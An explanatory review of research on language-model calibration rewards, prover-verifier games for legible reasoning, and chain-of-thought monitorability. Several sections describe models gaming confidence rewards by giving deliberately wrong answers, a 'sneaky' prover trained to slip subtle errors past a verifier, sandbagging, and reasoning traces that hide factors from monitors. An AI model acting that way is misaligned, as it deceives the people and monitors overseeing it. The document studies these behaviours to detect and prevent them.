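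The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. If an answer has probability p of being right, stating confidence q gives an expected score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q = p. ECE is not proper, since a system can bring it to zero by stating its overall accuracy every time. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Confidences of 95% and 99% fall in the same tenth of the scale, but giving each figure its own group would change the ECE in the bottom row to 0.39.

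### The incentive to guess

Models tend to be fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If a model gave too much probability to a whole class of responses, it could reduce its training error just by scaling those probabilities down, so training tends to remove this kind of error.

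A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If a person's birthday never appeared in its training data, it may spread its probability over all the dates in the year and then output one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

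Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but tests that count only right answers discourage this. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got over three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Guesses can also look better informed than they are. In the earlier version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues note that a guessing model gives a date such as "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be more honest.

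Their remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer and tell the model so in the question. A model with a probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering and zero from declining, so it should answer only if

p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of one point, the threshold is 50%. Penalties of three and nine points raise it to 75% and 90%.

Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. When the question did not state the scoring, this method made all four models less accurate, with Gemini's accuracy falling from 71% to 61%. A developer who judged models by accuracy would therefore reject the method. When the question stated a penalty, the method improved every model's score. It also helped when the stated penalty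 was zero, but in that case the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers and never decline.

The same experiment showed that the models were overconfident. When they answered without the double check, all four scored below zero with penalties of three and nine points, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### What training on correctness does to confidence

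Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems and tracked its confidence on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but after training it got only about 40% of the problems right.

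The paper does not specify which kind of confidence rose. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its ECE, so in the final AIME results, average stated confidence was at most 92% and average token confidence was at most 80%. The 0.98 must come from another measure.

Ma and colleagues conclude that this training makes calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Across five sets of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.25 for token probabilities and from 0.44 to 0.37 for stated percentages, while accuracy rose by 11 points. They base their conclusion on a measure that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for token probabilities but fell from 0.43 to 0.36 for stated percentages. Under the paper's formula it cannot exceed ECE, yet the final value for token probabilities does, so the researchers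 must have calculated it differently. Discrimination did get worse, as AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53, which is close to chance, for stated percentages.

The harm to calibration is clearer on subjects the training did not cover. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics with a correctness-only reward, and ECE on mathematics fell for all three. On other kinds of questions it rose, from 0.34 to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.44 to 0.53 for a Llama model, but only from 0.49 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B. Improving at mathematics justifies more confidence in mathematical answers, but not in answers about history.

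### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence counts too. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward is correctness minus the squared confidence error:

R = o − (q − o)².

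| Answer | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Right, at 90% confidence | 1 | 0.99 |
| Right, at 10% confidence | 1 | 0.19 |
| Wrong, at 90% confidence | 0 | −0.81 |
| Wrong, at 10% confidence | 0 | −0.01 |

For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when it states q = p, and that reward is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. In theory, then, the confidence term does not reduce accuracy.

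Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. ECE was 0.37 with correctness-only training and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% with correctness-only training and 62.1% with RLCR. On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

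The HotpotQA results also show that better discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Token probabilities from the model trained only on correctness had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's 0.69, but their ECE was 0.36. A separate model trained to predict which answers were right reduced ECE to 0.07, but this approach requires running two large models.

On six other question sets, the model trained on HotpotQA with RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.40 before either kind of training. An ECE of 0.21 is still large. If all the error were overconfidence, answers given with 90% confidence might be right only about 70% of the time.

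### Rewards that a model can game

A confidence reward can fail if a model is rewarded more for a deliberately wrong answer. If the reward were only the confidence term, −(q − o)², a model could answer "Unknown" to every question with 0% confidence and always get zero, the highest possible reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

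Adding a point for correctness prevents this only if the confidence term is not too heavy. If the developer multiplies that term by k, an honest model expects

p − k × p(1 − p).

With k = 2 and a 30% chance of being right, this comes to 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. If k is at most 1, an honest attempt never scores lower on average than a deliberate error.

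Tan and colleagues compared k = 2 with correctness-only training on a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed. The model's accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. This fits the theory, because a model gains most from giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. On mathematics problems, accuracy hardly changed on one dataset and fell to almost zero on another.

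They also worked out the general conditions for a reward that a model can't game in this way. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The reward is safe if

f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0).

Together, the equality and the requirement that both sides be zero or negative ensure that stating the true probability is never worse than stating another figure. If both sides were positive, the true probability would be the worst figure to state. The requirement also means that higher confidence never reduces the reward for a right answer or increases the reward for a wrong one. Because f(0) ≥ g(0), a right answer at zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one, so the model can't gain by answering wrongly.

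RLCR meets these conditions, with both sides of the equality at −2 and f(0) = g(0) = 0. Doubling the confidence term violates the last condition, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. A reward for correctness alone also meets them, with both sides at zero, but the model's stated confidence then has no effect on its reward. A logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, fails at low confidence. At 1% confidence, a right answer earns 1 + ln(0.01) ≈ −3.6, while a wrong one loses only 0.01.

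### The dispute over accuracy

A safe reward gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but training could still make it less accurate by accident. Ma and colleagues report that RLCR reduces accuracy. Their model solved 32.8% of the 2024 AIME problems after RLCR, compared with 40.0% after correctness-only training. The table compares average accuracy in three papers.

| Experiment | Model | Correctness only | RLCR |
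|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% |

The AIME result exaggerates the overall loss in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The 2024 examination has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. RLCR also did worse on the 2025 AIME but better on the other three sets. The 57.4% in the table is for a model that also had to state its confidence. Ma and colleagues report 60.4% for the same training when they took confidence from token probabilities instead, and RLCR's loss is larger against that figure.

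Tan and colleagues' results also suggest a small loss of accuracy. Their Qwen model was less accurate with the RLCR reward than with correctness-only training in nine of ten comparisons, but never by more than about two percentage points. RLCR sometimes did better on subjects not covered in training. Lee and Lee's Qwen3-8B got 51.0% right with RLCR and 47.2% with correctness-only training.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the model's parameters. They prove that when a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers, the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions. Training for accuracy makes right answers more likely, which raises average confidence, while training for calibration has to lower it.

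The proof's calibration adjustment assumes that the model's accuracy is fixed. In practice, raising an overconfident model's accuracy narrows the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, so some of what is counted as conflict in the proof would help calibration. The argument also fits RLCR poorly. At 90% confidence, RLCR's confidence term subtracts 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one, so for a very overconfident model this term also favours right answers.

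Their remedy, DCPO, trains the two goals separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. Training rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness, and uses a separate reward for the stated confidence. The target confidence combines whether the answer was right with the share of right answers across several attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 62.5% for a right attempt and 12.5% for a wrong one.

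DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and its ECE was slightly lower (0.128 versus 0.139). Without the separation, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. This comparison is better evidence for separating the two goals than the proof is, although it comes from one model.

Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it penalises the absolute distance from the target rather than the squared distance. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its attempts at a problem and can't tell which ones. If the two parts of the target count equally, the target is 85% for a right attempt and 35% for a wrong one. The model then minimises its average distance from the target by always stating 85%, which overstates its accuracy by 15 points. DCPO's low ECE suggests that this did little harm in the experiments,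 but the reward doesn't prevent it.

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, keeps the RLCR reward and also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning. It penalises the model for high confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong, and for a difference between that confidence and its confidence in the answer when the answer is right. On mathematics, accuracy was within half a percentage point of correctness-only training for both Qwen models but 2.8 points lower for the Llama model. All three models were better calibrated than with RLCR.

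RLCR therefore seems to lower accuracy by a point or two in most cases, and by much more for one Llama model. Damani and colleagues were promoting RLCR, while Ma and colleagues, and Lee and Lee, were each promoting a rival method, so a comparison by researchers with no method to promote would help. The largest model in any of these experiments has about eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger models that most people use.

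### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

The editor will usually rely on a commercial model whose training is secret. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The researchers preregistered their plans but departed from them in a few places, and they describe their comparison of hard and easy question sets as post hoc.

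The average hides errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got only 59% right. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and school reading questions, which were easy for them. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

Logic puzzles and trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty alone. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, predicts the age at death, and states how likely the prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared each stated probability with the actual one from US life tables. They switched to this scoring method after registering their plans.

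The models' average stated confidence was 34% for predictions within one year, where the actual probability was 10%, and 81% for predictions within 20 years, where the actual probability was 92%. Their confidence was lower on the harder task, but still too high. An editor therefore has most reason to doubt a high percentage on an obscure question.

On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six chat models, though the two groups also differ in age and size. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. If models failed to do so more often on the hardest puzzles, the remaining ones were easier than the full set.

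### Declining to answer

For newer models, the best-known published figures come from a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and described it as measuring "knowledge calibration". But its scores depend on whether models answer or decline, not on the confidence they state.

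The net score ranges from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer has no effect. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) page at the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The October update removed questions that had become too easy, so these scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

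Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 22% of its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong. It answered fewer questions correctly than Fable but was much more likely to decline. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%.

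A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. In September, before the update, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A system that declined every question would have a rate of zero, but its net score would also be zero.

Willingness to decline is related to calibration, because a model has to estimate how likely it is to be right to decide well whether to answer. With this scoring, it should answer whenever that likelihood is above 50%. But the decision shows only whether the model's estimate is above or below 50%. A model could decide correctly on every question and lead the ranking, yet be right only 60% of the time when it gives the editor a confidence of 90%.

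## What it costs to make reasoning readable

Rewarding a model only for right answers can distort its confidence and make its reasoning hard to follow. The reward does not depend on whether a person could check the solution, so the model may drift into any style of writing that gets it to the answer. Developers can train for readability as well, but they may have to accept lower accuracy or pay for more computing.

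In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) call a solution legible if a person or another trusted system can follow it well enough to spot any mistake. They trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for right answers. The model became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

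### The prover-verifier game

Their remedy was a game between two models. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. The researchers hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check.

A reward for convincing the verifier would teach the prover to be persuasive, whether or not it was right. The prover therefore plays two roles, and its prompt tells it which one to play. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Training goes in rounds:

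1. The researchers collect right and wrong solutions from the starting model and train the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They train the prover against this verifier, choosing one of the two roles at random for each problem.
3. They add the prover's new solutions, helpful and sneaky, to the verifier's training data and train a fresh verifier. A trick that fooled the old verifier now appears in the data with the label "wrong".
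4. They train a fresh prover against the new verifier, and repeat.

The problems have known answers, so a program can label each solution as right or wrong. The prover's reward depends on this label, on its role and on how far the verifier's score is above or below the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
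| Right, scored 0.8 above average | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, scored 0.8 above average | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right or wrong, scored below average | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that fails to convince the verifier is penalised, even in the helpful role. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first and penalised every solution that did not fit it by the same amount, but this worked worse. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

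The sneaky solutions became subtler in later rounds. One problem asks how much each of two flatmates should pay for paint at $50 a gallon, when they have 1,150 square feet to cover and a gallon covers 400. A sneaky solution from a late round adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow correctly from that figure, but they lead to four gallons instead of three, so each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

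In theory, the game can end in a state where the helpful prover is always right and convincing, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, with the verifier choosing its strategy first and the prover responding as well as it can. The proof assumes a prover that could learn to write any solution. Training real models is not guaranteed to reach such a state.

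### The legibility tax in 2024

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the training helped people by giving 75 paid checkers 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Across 15,983 judgements, checkers made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model heavily trained for correctness alone as on those from a less heavily trained one. Checkers judged solutions from the final helpful prover about as accurately as those from the starting model.

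The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model, but it gained only half as much accuracy as the model trained for correctness alone. Later researchers put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%, which would mean that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems. The 20-percentage-point gap between the two trained models is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost when a model is trained to make its solutions easy to check.

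The results depended on the size of the verifier. The game worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used about a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues add that they may have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

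The evidence about human checkers is weaker for misleading solutions than for helpful ones. According to the paper's abstract, people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. But this result comes from a pilot with ten checkers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so they might have done worse later just because they were tired. The main test also measured only how well people check at speed, and someone with ten minutes might have judged a long solution better.

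Current models solve nearly all problems of this kind, so the 20 points are not an estimate of what readable solutions cost today.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought their method might exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses by making its reasoning readable, because the model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its working in a readable form, much as a mathematician does rough work first and writes a clean proof afterwards.

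In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver for correctness alone and then stopped training it. A second model, the translator, receives the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, but it then loses points for making the answer more convincing than average. In its sneaky role, it has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it.

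| System | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from an ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

With the translator, the system got one fewer answer right out of 1,024. A small loss is expected, since the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The gap of almost 35 points between the translator and the ordinary prover probably overstates the benefit of separating the two jobs. The ordinary prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of its low accuracy. Separating the jobs also means the system has to write every solution twice.

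Kim and Lee report that the translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. These results are encouraging, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations more easily, and a short, tidy solution can still contain a mistake like the one about the paint. The models were also small and old, and the experiment covered only school mathematics.

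Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original solution, which leaves the steps in between unchecked. If the solver makes two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out, the translator could write a correct derivation of the same number, and the translation would still count as faithful. It would be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it would hide both mistakes from an auditor who wants to know how the solver works.

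A stricter test would be to split the translation into separate claims and check whether each one follows from the solver's text, as automatic fact-checkers check claims against documents. Researchers could also change a step in the solver's working and see whether the translation changes too. If it doesn't, the translator may be solving the problem itself.

### Reading traces for signs of misbehaviour

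A separate translator also lets developers leave the solver's own reasoning trace alone. A model rewarded for traces that look good can learn to produce them without changing its behaviour, so a clean trace is no longer good evidence that the model is behaving well. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI aims to avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on its models' traces. The company already uses automatic monitors to check the traces for signs of cheating and other misbehaviour.

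Such a monitor needs highly monitorable traces, but they do not have to be complete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that also knows this fact can still follow the trace.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposes three kinds of evaluation:

| Kind | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to detect |
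|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the prompt, for example by adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Choose a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and list them | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Choose a property of the output that they can measure reliably, such as cheating on a coding task | Whether the output has that property |

The metric, g-mean², multiplies two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

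g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

Sensitivity is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and specificity is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and behaves honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the honest ones has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it flagged every run, it would catch all the cheating but score zero, because its specificity would be zero.

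Intervention tests need an extra step, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it chooses option B in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. Let p₀ and p₁ stand for these two rates. The smallest share of the B answers in the hinted runs that the hint must have influenced is then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75%.

The monitor's sensitivity is 1 if it reports the hint's influence in at least 75% of those answers. If it reports it in only 45%, its sensitivity is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

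### Paying for monitorability with computing power

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer reasoning traces are typically easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read the trace than when they saw only the model's actions and final output. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, but there were exceptions, such as very low monitorability on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to shift answers to please the user.

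The researchers also trained models of different sizes, the largest using about a hundred times as much computation in initial training as the smallest. They compared models of equal capability, measured by average score on mathematics, science and coding tests. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI suggests that a larger model may be harder to monitor because it can do more of its reasoning internally between tokens.

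The smaller model needs more computation in total because it writes so many more tokens. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both this extra computation and lost capability. Suppose a large model and a small model each solve 60% of some tasks, but the large one costs $1 per task and the small one costs $3. Measured as extra computation, the tax is $2 per task. But the developer could also have spent the $3 on letting the large model reason for longer. If it would then solve 63%, the tax measured as lost capability is three percentage points of accuracy.

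OpenAI found only a small loss of capability. But it trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model did not fit the trend, so chance may have affected the comparison. The capability tests covered the same kinds of task as the training, and the results do not account for waiting time, which could matter to an editor who wants an answer in seconds.

Requesting more reasoning only when something looks suspicious takes less compute than requesting it every time. In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint. This made the models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit depended on the monitor seeing the new reasoning trace as well as the model's reply to the user, and the trace revealed more than the reply.

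### Criticism of the measurements

OpenAI's researchers found a flaw in how they had calculated the scores. They ran each problem 30 times with the hint or other change and 30 times without it, and kept every problem on which the change seemed to have an effect. If the true effect is zero, chance will still produce an apparent effect in the right direction about half the time. Keeping those problems lowers the monitor's score, because it is penalized for missing an effect that doesn't exist.

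Monitorability for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, seemed to fall late in one large training run. Guan and colleagues now think this was a false alarm because the model had largely stopped sandbagging by then, so the test was measuring noise. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, too few problems remained in the later stages of training to report a score. A test of this kind may therefore stop working as models behave better.

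The correction doesn't solve a deeper problem with intervention tests. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a hint causes an answer only if the model would not have given that answer without it. Nobody can observe the same run with and without the hint, so the metric has to rely on averages. If a monitor needs to report the hint in 75% of the answers, it gets a perfect score for reporting it in any 75%, even if the hint didn't cause some of those answers.

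Specificity is harder still to measure, because it requires runs that the hint did not influence. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that intervention tests usually can't identify such runs reliably. Suppose a hint favours B, but the model treats the hint as suspect and so picks C. A test that looks only for B will record no influence, and will count a monitor's correct report of influence as a false alarm. Bürger and colleagues therefore measure only sensitivity.

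They also give evidence that monitors can't always rely on a trace, even when the model needs it to reach the answer. They gave models difficult medical cases and counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without one. Among correct diagnoses that met this test, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and another clinical detail at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

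Bürger and colleagues explain how a reasoning trace can omit a factor that influenced the answer. A model might need its trace to convert laboratory results into familiar units, but take the patient's sex into account in a single internal step that does not appear in the text. They expect monitoring to work better when the monitored behaviour itself needs many steps of reasoning. This would explain why longer traces usually help but don't guarantee that any particular influence will appear. They tested four models from two families, and assumed that a trace should acknowledge any factor with more than a small effect on the answer.

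### A certified proof that nobody yet understood

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true even when the proof is not readable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the communities that work on Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, Mint reports. Dozens of people had already recompiled the code without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

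Understanding the proof takes much longer than checking it. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* reports that Alpöge estimates the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language and admits to not having mastered the surrounding mathematics. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who considered the proof extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understood it yet.

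Work to make it readable began at once. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the computer checks. According to unwire.hk, he also released a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians.

Alpöge and Claude did not have to give up any accuracy to make the proof checkable, because Lean accepts any valid proof, however hard it is to read. The work of explaining it came afterwards, and other people did some of it. Lean checked only the code, so an explanation in ordinary language may contain mistakes or use a different argument. This matters less to mathematicians than it would to an auditor, because mathematicians can learn from a good explanation even if it differs from the code.

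For many mathematicians, such learning is the purpose of the work. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), published ten weeks before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now produce solutions without that process, and the medallists fear that there will be too many true-or-false results to leave time for it.

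In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which took decades and runs to thousands of pages, is already more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in a similar way.

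The comparison is only partly convincing. People wrote the classification piece by piece, so each piece had at least one author who understood it. In November 2026, much of the Riemann proof had no author who understood it. Rubinstein's draft suggests that mathematicians can begin to understand such a proof within days when the result is famous enough, but they may be less willing to do the same for hundreds of lesser theorems.

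## How search, tools and longer reasoning change a model's confidence

A longer reasoning trace gives a monitor more to read, and a web search gives a user a source to check. If they also made the model more confident in its wrong answers, developers would have to choose between answers that are easy to check and confidence figures that are useful. Several researchers have reported such conflicts, but they measured confidence in quite different ways, and some of the conflicts shrink or disappear when we examine what each experiment counted.

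### Confidence in wrong answers

In the most direct test, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (*The Confidence Dichotomy*, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with three billion parameters, factual questions with and without a search engine. They also gave it mathematics problems with and without a code interpreter, which runs short programs that the model writes. In a third version of each test, they first used reinforcement learning to train the model to use the tool.

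Their measure is the mean confidence on incorrect predictions, which counts only the questions that the model got wrong in all three versions:

MCIP = (1 / n) × Σ qᵢ.

Here n is the number of those questions and qᵢ is the model's confidence in its wrong answer to question i. A lower score is better. The questions are the same each time, so a change in the score can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. The table shows this score, with the model's accuracy on all questions in brackets.

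| Questions | Tool | From memory | With the tool | With the tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

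Confidence in wrong answers rose when models used search and fell when they ran code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback from the tools. A faulty program often stops with an error message, though it can also run and give a wrong answer. A search engine nearly always returns something. If the editor's system looks for the road bridge at Aldermouth and finds only a page about the railway bridge, that page still has the name of the town, the word "bridge" and an opening date. The researchers suggest that models wrongly treat such overlap as support, and treat the act of searching as a sign that the answer has been checked. They did not test this explanation separately.

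The experiment also doesn't show how much of the change comes from the tool. On Natural Questions, letting the untrained model search accounts for only about a third of the rise from 0.879 to 0.948. The rest appeared after the training, which may have caused part of it. The two tools were also used on different subjects, so search might have a different effect on mathematics, or code on factual questions.

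A larger problem is that the measure leaves out right answers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. Answering from memory, the model got 15.5% of Natural Questions right. If its confidence averaged 88% across all the questions, it was about 72 percentage points too confident. After training with search, it got 43.1% right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53. Search would then have narrowed the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, even though the model was more confident in its remaining wrong answers. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives a gap of 67 points from memory, compared with an ECE of 0.70 with search, so search didn't help there.

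By the same reasoning, code looks less helpful. On AIME 2024, the untrained model became less confident when it could run code, but its accuracy also fell, from 12.2% to 4.4%, so its calibration was probably no better. After training, its ECE was still 0.69.

### A reward for search agents

Xuan and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence with rewards that depend on confidence, starting with RLCR, which subtracts the squared confidence error from the reward. Without search, RLCR usually lowers accuracy by a point or two. With search, accuracy fell in eight of nine comparisons, by 3 to 21 points. The three-billion-parameter model answered only 22.3% of Natural Questions correctly, though its ECE fell to 0.09.

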